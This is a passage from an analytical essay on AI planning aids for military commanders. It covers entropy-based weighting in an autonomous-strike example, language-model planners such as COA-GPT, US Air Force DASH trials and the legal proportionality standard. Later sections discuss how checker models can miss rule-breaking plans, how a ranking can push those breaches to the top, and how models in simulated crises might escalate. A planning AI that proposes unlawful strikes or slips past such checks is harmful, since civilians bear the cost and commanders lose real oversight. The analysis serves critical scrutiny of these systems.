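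The commander makes the final choice, but the weights affect which options the commander sees, because they steer the simulated forces' decisions during the runs.

### The worked example

The example concerns an armed autonomous system, not a staff's plans. A column of light enemy armour is slowly approaching a friendly patrol, and the system must decide whether to strike. Akay and colleagues score each situation on two attributes. Force protection represents the military advantage of striking, and proportionality represents the ethical side. A higher proportionality score means the system is more likely to have permission to strike.

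The two "alternatives" the team ranks are scenarios, or families of situations, and the ranking shows in which of them the system would be better used. The data are synthetic. The team drew 1,200 numbers from a distribution to stand in for a simulation, 300 for each combination of scenario and attribute. The description includes details such as the system's 92% recall for non-combatants, but the team doesn't use them to calculate the weights. The sensors detect no civilians in the area, which makes it hard to say what the proportionality scores represent.

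| | Force protection | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, scenario 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Mean score, scenario 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Variance, scenario 1 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Variance, scenario 2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Shares of variance | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.20 / 0.80 |
| Expert's prior | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.10 / 0.90 |

The variance measures how much the score varies around its mean across runs. The team divides each variance by the attribute's total over both scenarios to get the shares, so scenario 1's share for force protection is 7.0 ÷ 9.5 = 0.74. The prior is a human expert's probabilities for the same two scenarios, given before the runs.

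### Three ways to compute the weights

All three methods use entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If $p_{rs}$ is scenario $s$'s share of the variance in attribute $r$, the attribute's entropy is

$$E_r = -\sum_s p_{rs}\ln p_{rs}$$

This is zero when one scenario has all the variance, and it is highest when the scenarios have equal shares.

The simplest method, which Akay and colleagues call the information contents weight, makes each attribute's weight proportional to its entropy. Force protection has an entropy of 0.576 and proportionality has one of 0.500, so their weights are 0.54 and 0.46.

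The information-gain weight brings in the expert. It depends on how far the simulated shares differ from the expert's prior $q_{rs}$. The published figures match the standard formula for relative entropy:

$$G_r = \sum_s p_{rs}\log\frac{p_{rs}}{q_{rs}}$$

The result is 0.0014 for force protection, where the expert's prior was close to the simulated shares, and 0.0193 for proportionality, where the prior was further from them. Dividing each result by their total gives force protection a weight of 0.07 and proportionality a weight of 0.93.

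The difference weight uses only the simulated data. It is meant to show how informative each attribute is relative to the others, and its formula is

$$D_r = E_r - \sum_{j \neq r}(1 - E_j)$$

Both attributes score 0.0767, so each gets a weight of 0.50.

The weighted sums of the mean scores then rank the scenarios:

| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
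|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information contents | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Information gain | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |
| Difference | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.50** | 9.00 |

The information-gain weights reverse the ranking. Akay and colleagues take this as evidence that human judgement matters and should enter through the prior, before the simulation starts. The reversal also means that whoever chooses the weighting formula can determine which scenario ranks first. Scenario 1 comes first whenever the weight on force protection is above 6/13, or about 0.46. That threshold could be more useful to a commander than any of the three rankings, because it leaves the commander to judge whether force protection deserves that much weight.

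### The formulas with other numbers

The checks that follow apply the published formulas to new numbers and are not in the paper.

Suppose the variance of one attribute splits 0.5 to 0.5 between two scenarios, and the variance of another splits 0.9 to 0.1. Their entropies are 0.693 and 0.325, so the information contents method gives them weights of 0.68 and 0.32. The first attribute gets the larger weight, although Akay and colleagues say it should count for less than the second.

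The usual entropy method does the opposite and gives a criterion with lower entropy a higher weight. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024), an engineering paper, explains that such a criterion provides more information for telling the options apart. In the standard steps, given by Mukhametzyanov (2021) in *Specific Character of Objective Methods for Determining Weights of Criteria*, the entropy is scaled to a maximum of 1, and the weight is proportional to 1 minus the scaled entropy. Applied to the shares in the example, this rule gives force protection a weight of 0.38 and proportionality 0.62, and scenario 2 wins by 9.2 to 8.2. The ranking from the information contents method therefore depends on what may be a mistake in the formula.

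The information contents method can give civilian deaths a weight of zero, as it does in the earlier choice between a plan certain to kill 10 civilians and one with a 5% chance of killing 150. All the variance in civilian deaths belongs to the second plan, so the shares are 0 and 1, the entropy is zero, and the weight is zero. The software would then compare the plans on the other criteria alone, even though the choice depends heavily on how a commander feels about civilian deaths.

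The information-gain method has a different fault. If the expert's prior for an attribute matches the simulation exactly, $G_r$ is zero and the attribute gets no weight. In the example, the expert gave scenario 1 a probability of 0.10 for proportionality, against a simulated share of 0.20. Had the expert said 0.17, the weight on proportionality would have fallen from 0.93 to 0.48, and scenario 1 would have ranked first. At 0.20, proportionality would have had no weight. So the better the expert understands the ethical side of a situation, the less weight the software gives it. If the expert's priors match the simulation for every attribute, all the gains are zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

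A large $G_r$ could still be useful as a warning that the simulation behaved differently from what the expert expected. That is a good reason for the staff to look at the attribute before trusting the results, but not a reason to multiply its weight by thirteen.

The difference method always gives equal weights when there are two attributes. In fact the printed formula does so for any number of them. With $R$ attributes, multiplying out the sum gives

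$$D_r = \sum_{j} E_j - (R - 1)$$

and the right-hand side is the same for every attribute, whatever the simulation found. The paper's wording describes a slightly different calculation, in which the software subtracts the average entropy of the other attributes. That version can't produce weights at all, because the differences always add up to zero and the last step divides by their total. Averaging the terms $(1 - E_j)$ instead of adding them would let the weights differ with three or more attributes, though with two they would still be equal. A staff that wants equal weights can have them without running anything.

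### Variation and moral importance

Repairing these formulas would still leave a deeper problem, because how much a measure varies doesn't show how much it matters morally. All three methods compute weights from variances, and one also uses a prior. The software uses the mean scores only afterwards, when it adds up the totals. If one plan kills about 40 civilians in every run and another kills about 4, the difference of 36 deaths has no effect on the weight given to civilian deaths. That weight is affected by whether the first plan's toll varies between 39 and 41 or between 30 and 50. Running the simulation more times would measure this variation more precisely but wouldn't help determine how bad 36 deaths are.

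Like entropy weights, the swing weights in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* depend on how much the options differ, but they also require the commander to judge how much that difference matters, which entropy weights do not.

Weights of this kind also change with the list of options. Mukhametzyanov compared two sets of eight alternatives of the same type, judged on the same five criteria with similar ranges, and expected similar weights from both. The usual entropy method gave the fourth criterion a weight of 0.223 in the first set and 0.134 in the second. Replacing one of the eight alternatives in the first set raised that criterion's weight there to 0.249. When he pooled all sixteen alternatives, the entropy weights ranked one first, while two other data-based methods ranked a different one first. If planning software set weights this way,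 the weight on civilian harm could fall by 40% between one batch of draft plans and the next, even if no one's view of its importance had changed. Mukhametzyanov calls it "erroneous" to think that weights are objective because a technical procedure produced them.

Akay and colleagues reply that moral importance is already in the utility scales, which the human approves before the runs, so the weights don't have to reflect it. This is partly right, because the scales do let a commander's view affect the result. If a commander who cares a great deal about proportionality doubles every score on its scale, the variances in both scenarios quadruple. The shares and the weights stay the same, but the totals change. With the information contents weights, scenario 2 now scores higher, 13.5 to 11.8.

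But if the scales already reflect each criterion's importance, the software shouldn't add further weights. Suppose the commander has approved scales on which one unit of force protection is worth one unit of proportionality. The correct totals are then 15 + 4 = 19 for scenario 1 and 8 + 10 = 18 for the other, so scenario 1 is slightly better. Equal weights keep that ranking. The information-gain weights make one unit of proportionality worth about 13 units of force protection, which overrides the exchange rate the commander approved. If the two scales aren't comparable, the weights have to set the exchange rate, which can't be derived from the variances. The reply works best for the difference method, whose formula can't change the approved scales.

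*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing autonomous systems, combines the scores of successful tests without weights, by taking the lowest. Taking the lowest mean score for each scenario here would put scenario 2 first, by 8 to 4, though comparing a 4 on one scale with an 8 on another again assumes that the scales match.

There is little evidence on whether entropy weights reflect what people value. *A Strong Sustainability Paradigm Based Analytical Hierarchy Process (SSP-AHP) Method* (2023), a study of healthcare systems, compared two sets of computed weights with an expert's. The entropy weights reflected the expert's preferences less accurately than weights from CRITIC, a method based on how much the criteria vary and how closely they correlate. One civilian case can't establish whether the same is true in war, and nobody seems to have made the comparison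 with military officers.

Variance is easier to defend as a way to decide what to simulate next. Akay and colleagues also want their measures to guide the search towards situations where high risks could occur, and a large spread in civilian harm is a sensible reason to run more cases of that kind. An error there wastes computing time or misses a bad case, which is serious, but it doesn't change the weight given to anyone's life.

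### Penalties that a designer sets

The 2025 research received US Defense Department funding through a subcontract to the University of New South Wales (UNSW), and it may be connected with the Pentagon programme on ethical benchmarks that UNSW (2025) joined. The only follow-up so far appears to be a preprint from the university's Canberra campus, *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026), which takes its simulation approach from earlier work by Abbass and has not been peer reviewed. It studies a civilian task in which a swarm of simulated drones should drive birds away from the runways at Sydney airport without injuring them or breaking formation.

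In this work, a human designer sets the penalties for bad outcomes. The preprint also criticises averaging with fixed weights, because going from no injuries to one may matter more than going from 1,000 to 1,001. The 2025 paper uses this kind of averaging to get its totals.

One alternative is a "point of indifference". The designer takes the ratio of the penalty for poor flocking to the penalty for injury, which in the example can range from about 0.32 to 0.58, and picks a threshold of 0.4. Below the threshold, injury has a weight of 1 and flocking has none. Above it, flocking gains weight, slowly at first and then faster. A military designer could use the same idea to let civilian harm decide between plans until the danger to the mission became severe. The commander would have to choose the threshold, but officers can at least debate how severe the danger must be before they weigh it against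 civilian harm. The method handles only two factors at a time.

The other alternative, the region method, divides the possible combinations of penalties into regions and gives each region its own curve. When injury and flocking penalties are both high, this method treats the situation as very bad, but the indifference method may assign it a low penalty because the ratio between the two penalties is small. The designer has to decide which method is appropriate.

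Penalties are still compensatory, so a plan that shells a hospital can score better than one that delays enough convoys. The preprint advises designers to work out limits on how the penalties can add up before choosing their sizes.

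## Language models that draft courses of action

A language model can accept a limit written as an ordinary sentence, so nobody has to choose a penalty or write a formula. An officer can type "no artillery within 500 metres of the clinic" above the mission description and get back plans that mostly comply. How often they violate the limit depends on how the planner turns the sentence into orders and on what other checks the plans go through.

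*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) includes the full instructions given to the US Army Research Laboratory's planner of the same name, so it shows the process in unusual detail. The planner used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 Vision, OpenAI models from late 2023, so its scores are out of date, but its design is still useful for finding where an ethical limit could go.

### From prompt to plan

Goecks and Waytowich put everything the model needed into the prompt, the text it receives before it starts writing, instead of retraining it. The prompt first gives the model the role of a commander's assistant. It then lists two permitted commands, a template for the answer, and three short notes on doctrine that name the standard forms of manoeuvre, attack and defence. Next, it states the mission, which is to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the far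 corner of the map. It ends with the coordinates of the four bridges and a list of every unit on both sides, with its type and position.

The model gives each plan a name, a description of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. Software draws the plan on a map. An officer can then ask for changes in plain English, and the model rewrites the plan. Once the officer approves it, another program turns the commands into moves in a simulated battle.

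The template requires the model to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five screening criteria. The fifth, completeness, becomes a rule that every unit must have a command. A human staff uses these criteria as tests that a plan can fail, but the model just writes that its plan passes. The template also puts this explanation in the overview, before the commands, so it can't be a review of them.

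One of the two commands sends a unit to a point on the map and has it fight any enemy it meets on the way. The other sends it to attack a particular enemy unit. The sample plan in the prompt also uses a plain "move" command, which isn't on the list of permitted commands. The list has no command to hold fire, wait or give a warning. If an officer added that a clinic stands beside one of the bridges, the model could send every unit across the other three. But however clearly the prompt said not to shoot near the clinic, the model would have no permitted way to order a unit to cross that bridge and hold fire.

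### The simulated battle

The battle, Operation TigerClaw, runs in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units attack 17 enemy units. The game's standard program controls the enemy, which mostly defends fixed positions at the crossings. The score is

$$S = 10\,(B - R + K - L)$$

where $B$ counts units that advance over a bridge, $R$ counts retreats back over one, $K$ counts enemy units destroyed and $L$ counts friendly units lost. This is a compensatory score in which destroying one enemy unit exactly makes up for losing a friendly one. Seizing the objective, which is the point of the mission, earns nothing by itself.

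Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with a human expert and with earlier reinforcement-learning programs. The expert played 15 times with a mouse and keyboard and could give new orders throughout. The best of the earlier programs had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT took seconds to write a plan, but each unit received one command at the start and followed it to the end.

The text-only version, with no human help, scored higher on average than all the reinforcement-learning programs. A version that also received a map image did about as well as those programs. Human advice raised scores further, and the best version's average came within 3.4% of the expert's. The advice was the same two instructions every time, such as having both aviation units attack the enemy's aviation unit. The improvement therefore shows that the model could follow sensible tactical advice from people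 who already knew the scenario.

The sample is also small. Each version of COA-GPT was tested in 50 battles, but these were ten runs each of only five plans. The game is mostly deterministic, so the researchers attribute the variation in results to differences between the plans. Five plans are too few to say much about a gap of 3.4%.

COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, probably because it couldn't adjust its orders during the battle, as Goecks and Waytowich suggest. The expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy units, yet its total score was nearly equal to COA-GPT's, so COA-GPT must have earned more points at the bridges. The total score therefore doesn't show a difference in casualties that a commander would want to see, although the paper reports casualties separately.

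### What the battle left out

TigerClaw contains no civilians. The published prompt doesn't mention the law of armed conflict or rules of engagement, and the score doesn't account for civilian harm. Goecks and Waytowich say that staff can set planning constraints when they use the system, but the only constraints in the published prompt concern the commands and the format of the answer.

The law would matter even on a battlefield without civilians, because it also protects soldiers who surrender. In the game, units fight until one side destroys the other, so a plan can't gain or lose points for accepting a surrender.

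A high score in TigerClaw therefore provides no evidence about whether the planner would respect legal limits, but the same setup could be used to test this. A researcher could place a clinic on the map, add one sentence about it to the prompt, generate several hundred plans, and count how many lead to shooting near the clinic. Repeating the test without that sentence would show how much difference it made.

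### Planners since 2024

The South Korean proposal by Park and colleagues covers more of the staff's work. A language model would extract tasks and constraints from the higher headquarters' order. Other programs would combine maps, weather and sensor reports into a picture of the enemy, generate options, and wargame them against the enemy's likely plans. Park and colleagues write that current AI can generate every possible option if it has good data on routes and forces, but they haven't tested the system.

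In the design by Park and colleagues, a simple rule-based program would mark hospitals and cultural heritage sites as "civil considerations" early on, when it analyses the area. Later steps don't seem to take these sites into account. Park and colleagues propose comparing plans by their probability of success, estimated damage and reliability, but don't specify whose damage counts. Their outline of a military order has no entry for rules of engagement, and their example of a constraint is a river. They insist on ethical grounds that human commanders must make the final decision, which would leave the commander to notice if the recommended plan runs past a hospital.

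Charles River Analytics, an American contractor, uses reinforcement learning instead of a language model. *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods* (Harradon, Golan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that combines a neural network with a small programming language written for the task. The language reduces an enormous number of possible actions to a compact set, and people can interpret the resulting plans. By the company's own account, it tested the method in StarCraft II with added naval forces, and a simplified model of the battle ran about 10,000 times faster than real time. The company's public summary mentions no legal or ethical check, though the method could easily accommodate one because a program can't choose an action that its language can't express.

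The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced Thunderforge in March 2025. The system, led by Scale AI, is meant to help large regional headquarters plan. The Unit doesn't appear to have published test results or a description of how Thunderforge would apply rules of engagement.

A newer Pentagon project is closer to choosing targets than to general planning. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the results into options for commanders within seconds. The Pentagon says humans will keep authority over targeting decisions and it will test the system for compliance with American legal and ethical obligations. This is more than most developers have said on the subject, but so far the Pentagon has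 only promised the tests. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more figures than the other developers. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software companies and a military team spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building planning tools alongside the people who would use them. The Air Force doesn't name the companies or explain how each tool works. Its officials mention the risks of large language models, so some of the tools probably use such models. In May 2026, the Air Force linked several tools in a larger experiment called MASH.

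| Experiment | Task | With software | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 3 options in about 16 minutes |
| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | Generate courses of action | Under 1 minute; 97% viable for the best tool | About 19 minutes; 48% viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | Assess targets, match weapons and generate courses of action | 5 or 6 taskings in about an hour, by one captain's account | 1 tasking in 50 to 60 minutes |

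Accounts of DASH 2 differ on how good the software's options were. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the work, as saying that the machines' options "weren't necessarily completely viable". These accounts can both be true if the people also made many mistakes.

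The mistakes were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes software that proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather. Such errors are harder to find when there are many solutions to check. The Department of War reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. It also reports that in one case, a single adjustment would have raised validity from 70% to more than 90%. At 70% validity, 90 of every 300 solutions would be invalid.

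The 97% in DASH 3 also needs careful interpretation. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, compares the best tool with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the tool's developers had prepared its data thoroughly by adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form the software could use. The human participants got about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

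The experiment also did little to test how the software handled weather, which it had handled poorly a few months earlier. Henley explains that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but a tool that doesn't hallucinate can still choose the wrong weapon for cloudy weather.

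None of these accounts describes a legal or ethical check. Henley says that the DASH 3 tools considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. She doesn't define "viable and tactically valid" further, and nothing she describes would stop a plan that breaks the rules of engagement from getting that label. The Air Force may apply such checks elsewhere, since generating options is only one of 13 steps in its model of planning.

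MASH raises the question of which tool should do the checking. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a chain of three functions. The first recommends what actions a force can take against a target, the second ranks the means of carrying them out, and the third adds supporting forces to make a complete plan. Each could come from a different company. A legal check in the first function would stop a forbidden strike before anyone builds a plan around it, but would miss any harm added by the third. For example, the third function might support a lawful strike on a radar with a cyberattack that cuts the power to a hospital.

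DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that analysis of the MASH data was still under way, with early signs of much faster decisions. Another DASH followed in July 2026, and Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes its tools as recommending actions against targets and generating rapid courses of action. According to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, the Air Force designed the series so that successful tools can move to classified networks for operational use. Someone will have to decide where the legal limits go before the tools make that move.

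### Where a limit can enter

The easiest place to put an ethical constraint is the prompt, where an officer can change it in seconds and anyone can read it. This makes forbidden plans less likely but doesn't rule them out. If one plan in 100 breaks the rule and breaches are independent, a list of ten plans has about a 10% chance of containing at least one breach, and a list of 300 has about a 95% chance ($1 - 0.99^{300}$). The constraint can also conflict with the rest of the prompt. If the prompt requires destroying all hostile forces and also keeping fire away from a clinic where some of them are sheltering, the model can't satisfy both instructions, and its output may not mention the conflict.

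When the rules are too long to paste into the prompt, software can search a store of documents for passages that resemble the request and add the closest matches. The staff then knows which version of the rules the model received and can trace a plan back to particular paragraphs. But the search can miss a relevant paragraph. Suppose paragraph 4 permits artillery against enemy mortars, and an annex forbids it near "facilities listed by the civil affairs officer". A request about mortars will probably retrieve paragraph 4 but may well miss the annex, which never mentions mortars, and the model then drafts a forbidden plan while citing a real rule. If the rules run to only 20 pages, like the DASH 3 briefing, including them all would be safer.

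Developers can train a model to respect a limit by rewarding it for plans that comply or by giving it examples of such plans. The model then tends to respect the limit even when an officer forgets to mention it. But training can't guarantee that any particular plan complies, and nobody can read the limit in the trained network. Training is also slow, and developers would have to retrain a program like the one that learned from 112,000 battles whenever the rules of engagement changed. It seems better suited to permanent prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking civilians. Even then, a model trained too strongly against violence may refuse to plan a lawful attack, and an officer in a hurry may switch to a less restrictive model.

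A separate checking program can give a guarantee, but only about what it measures. COA-GPT's output would be fairly easy to check because each command names a unit and either a target or a point on the map. A program could reject every command to attack an enemy within 500 metres of a listed clinic, but it could miss attacks that result from commands to advance to a point. Suppose the clinic is beside Bridge Wolf, and a tank unit has orders to cross there and fight its way to the objective. The command passes because the objective is far from the clinic, but the tanks then open fire on the first enemies they meet, who are defending the bridge. To catch this, the program would have to simulate the route, and its result would depend on the simulation's accuracy.

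Rules written in ordinary prose need a different checker, either a person or a second language model, unless someone first translates them into a formal language, as in the naval mission orders and Principles2Plan. A second language model can read "avoid unnecessary damage to the town" and judge whether a plan complies, but it makes mistakes too. If 15 of 300 plans break a rule and the checker misses one in ten of those, an average of 1.5 get through. Breaking a rule often brings a military advantage, so a program that ranks the remaining plans by their chance of success will tend to put the missed breaches near the top. A checker based on the same model as the planner might also make the same errors and miss far more than one in ten.

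A legal adviser can judge whether expected civilian harm is excessive, which none of these programs can do reliably, and can ask where the casualty estimate came from. Legal review ensures that an accountable person has applied the law to the plans and facts presented, but it doesn't cover plans the adviser never sees. Reviewing 300 options at five minutes each would take 25 hours, so in practice the adviser sees a shortlist chosen by the ranking program. Lawyers would therefore do well to review the prompt, the list of protected sites and the ranking criteria before the software runs, as well as the few plans it produces. A separate problem is that a tired adviser may read the fifth plan less carefully than the first.

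### Simulated crises and legal questions

Some researchers study what language models choose when they make the decisions themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had advanced models play the leaders of opposing states in simulated crises, according to Park and colleagues. Park and colleagues conclude that such models can respond strategically to an adversary and assess escalation under uncertainty. They also cite Payne for experiments in which Claude, GPT and Gemini models generated and compared attack and response options in scenarios related to the Iran-Israel conflict.

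Park and colleagues take these results as encouraging for automated planning, but a model that can reason about escalation won't necessarily avoid it. It could explain why a strike is likely to widen a war and order the strike anyway. Park and colleagues don't say how often the models escalated, or whether experienced officers given the same briefing would have chosen differently. Without those figures, a commander can't tell from the experiments whether to expect more aggressive options from a model than from a human staff.

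A model playing a head of state can also negotiate, back down or do nothing, which a staff planner can't. COA-GPT received an order to destroy the enemy and two ways of attacking, so even a very cautious model would have produced an attack. A more useful experiment for planning would give officers and models the same missions, each with room for several lawful plans, and compare the civilian harm expected from the plans they propose. It would need many missions, because if models proposed the more harmful plan in 6 of 20 cases and officers in 3 of 20, the difference could easily be chance.

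The 2026 survey of how 20 language models judge wars didn't test whether they can tell a lawful attack from an unlawful one, so a separate test is needed. It should report both how often a model approves unlawful attacks and how often it rejects lawful ones, because a model that calls every attack unlawful would make no errors of the first kind but would be useless to a staff. The test should also include cases where nobody asks a legal question. Almost any recent model can probably state the rule that protects hospitals, but when the prompt asks only for a fast attack, a planner has to notice that one of the 40 buildings on its map is a hospital and that the quickest route for the artillery's shells passes close to it.

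Such a test can have clear answers for deliberate attacks on civilians or for strikes on a marked hospital that nobody is misusing. Proportionality is harder to score because experienced lawyers and commanders can disagree about the same facts. Researchers have to decide whose judgement counts as correct before they can mark a model right or wrong on those cases.

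## Commanders' judgement as the standard

A planning aid meant to reflect a commander's judgement could be built to any of four standards. It could copy one commander's choices, follow the average of a panel, stay within what the law expects of a "reasonable commander", or find the best decision, whether or not any officer recognises it as best. A tool can meet one of these standards and fail the others, even in an ordinary case.

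### One strike judged four ways

Suppose a commander's staff is considering shelling an ammunition depot and expects the attack to kill 20 civilians. Past decisions suggest that the commander accepts up to 25 civilian deaths for a target like this. Nine officers on a panel give their own limits as 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 30, 40 and 100. A legal adviser thinks a reasonable commander could decide either way. Another 60 people are sheltering in a cellar next door, but the staff has no reasonable way of finding this out.

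| Target | Verdict on the strike |
|---|---|
| This commander's choices | Approve (limit 25) |
| The panel's mean limit | Approve (limit 25) |
| The panel's majority | Reject (six of nine) |
| The reasonable commander | Either decision is lawful |
| The right answer | Reject, unless the depot is worth 80 deaths |

A model that approves the strike has copied this commander's judgement correctly. Its approval is also consistent with the panel's mean limit, but that mean is well above the median of 10 because one officer's limit is 100. Two-thirds of the panel would refuse the strike. If the commander's limit were 200, a model that copied it just as accurately would recommend attacks that no reasonable commander would order.

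The targets also need different evidence. A developer can record one commander's choices, but there may be few of them, and a perfect copy would not reveal that commander's mistakes. A survey can measure a panel's views, which was the aim of the REV survey. Court judgments are the obvious evidence about the reasonable commander, but few of them deal with proportionality. A developer can test for the right answer only in cases so clear that nobody disputes them.

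### The reasonable commander in law

The First Additional Protocol doesn't mention a reasonable commander. The standard grew out of court judgments, legal advice and statements by governments.

Part of the standard is that commanders are judged on the information available to them at the time. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg judged General Lothar Rendulic, whose troops had laid waste to Finnmark, in northern Norway, as they retreated. He had feared a Soviet pursuit that didn't come. The judges thought he might have been wrong, but they acquitted him on the charge concerning this destruction because he could honestly have reached his decision from the facts as he saw them. The case was about military necessity, and lawyers now apply the same idea to proportionality. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders have to decide on the information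 reasonably available to them at the time.

The other part concerns values, since a commander with excellent information could still give civilian lives almost no weight. In its 2000 report on NATO's bombing campaign, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh military advantage against civilian harm in the same way. It also expected commanders from different armies to disagree in close cases. It proposed using the values of the "reasonable military commander", and thought such commanders would often agree on when an attack was clearly disproportionate. In the *Galić* judgment of 2003, on the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances could have expected.

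The law therefore judges a decision by the information the commander actually had, if he made reasonable use of it, and by the values of a reasonable commander. A careful commander can pass this test despite faulty intelligence, but an honest one can still fail if he is callous.

The standard also allows a range of decisions. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court said that judges should ask whether a reasonable commander was permitted to make the decision, not whether they would have made it themselves. The statute of the International Criminal Court leaves even more room, because it makes an attack a crime only if the expected harm is "clearly" excessive. A model that gives a single limit on civilian deaths can't represent such a range. Averaging officers' answers also doesn't establish what a reasonable commander would decide, since most officers in an army could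 have the same bad habit.

Some cases are clear. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard 2018), a Chatham House paper, gives an example from military manuals, quoted in Just Security, in which an attack on a lone fuel tanker deep inside a crowded city would cause excessive harm. In less clear cases, even which factors to weigh is open to argument. One session at an expert meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross dealt with whether protecting one's own force is relevant to proportionality. Two officers who disagree on this will set different limits for the same strike even if they value civilian lives equally.

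A further problem for planning software is that the legal test applies to individual attacks, not to whole plans. EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains that the test compares the harm expected from a specific attack with the advantage anticipated. Suppose a course of action has three strikes that together will kill 30 civilians and open the road to a besieged town. The total may look acceptable, but if 25 of the deaths come from a strike on a minor radio mast, that strike could still be unlawful.

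### How many deaths experts would allow

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether experts could apply the proportionality rule consistently. The participants were 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American laypeople. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a Hebrew report on the same experiment, gives most of the detail. The officers had served for 17 years on average, and 62% had combat experience. About 70% of the academics considered themselves qualified to join an official inquiry.

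Everyone read two scenarios from the same war, in which country B has invaded country A without justification. In one, A can strike B's general headquarters, which has considerable strategic value. In the other, A can strike a fairly small air base, one of three, which has only tactical value. In both scenarios, the target is near a densely populated area, the chance to attack will probably be gone the next day, and A has no less harmful way to gain the same advantage.

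Participants first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who said it was then chose whether the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, with almost any number of civilian deaths, or only up to a number of deaths that they named. They could also say they had no reasoned answer. The academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than the laypeople did, which suggests that they understood the principle.

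Their numbers varied enormously. The middle half in this table runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

| Group | Headquarters: median (middle half) | Headquarters: mean | Air base: median (middle half) | Air base: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 2,027 | 50 (15–100) | 527 |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 11,448 | 50 (20–100) | 30,888 |
| Laypeople | 47.5 (10–100) | 53,393 | 40 (12–100) | 90,259 |

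The officers' mean answers are useless as a standard. They would allow A to kill almost three times as many civilians to hit the small air base as to hit the headquarters. Among 99 officers, one answer of a million for the headquarters and one of three million for the air base would produce almost exactly the reported standard deviations. A developer who calibrated a model to the average officer would in effect be calibrating it to one or two people.

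The median is safer, but it can hide differences between targets. On average, individual officers allowed significantly more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as one would expect from the law. But the median was 50 for both, so a model fitted to it would treat the two targets as equally valuable.

Statman and colleagues looked for an explanation of the spread and found that nationality made a large difference, while the academics' fields and the officers' combat experience made no real difference. For the headquarters, the middle half of the American officers' answers spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israeli officers, and the Americans generally allowed more deaths. The researchers suggested, as a modest test of agreement, that the width of the middle half should not exceed the median. No national group of academics or officers passed this test for either target.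 Academics from outside the United States came closest, with a width-to-median ratio of 1.15 for the headquarters, and the American officers were furthest away, at 5.43.

The experiment also varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the scenarios, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and whether the text mentioned an estimate of 30 deaths. The report concludes that these details influenced academics and laypeople but not officers. The evidence for this is weak, because only two of nine statistical tests reached even the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about one.

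The main finding about disagreement is stronger, though it has limits. The figures for the headquarters come from only 66 of the academics and 99 of the officers, because many participants gave no number. The scenarios also give little information about what the attack would achieve. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who replies to the study in the same report, attributes part of the spread to different estimates of the military advantage. Two officers with the same values would name different limits if one expected the loss of the headquarters to end the war and the other expected B to set up a new one by morning. A real staff has intelligence estimates that would narrow this gap.

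In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan explains that turning military value into a permitted number of deaths means multiplying it by a coefficient, but "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". A programmer would need the same number to code a limit on excessive harm. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article on the study, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance.

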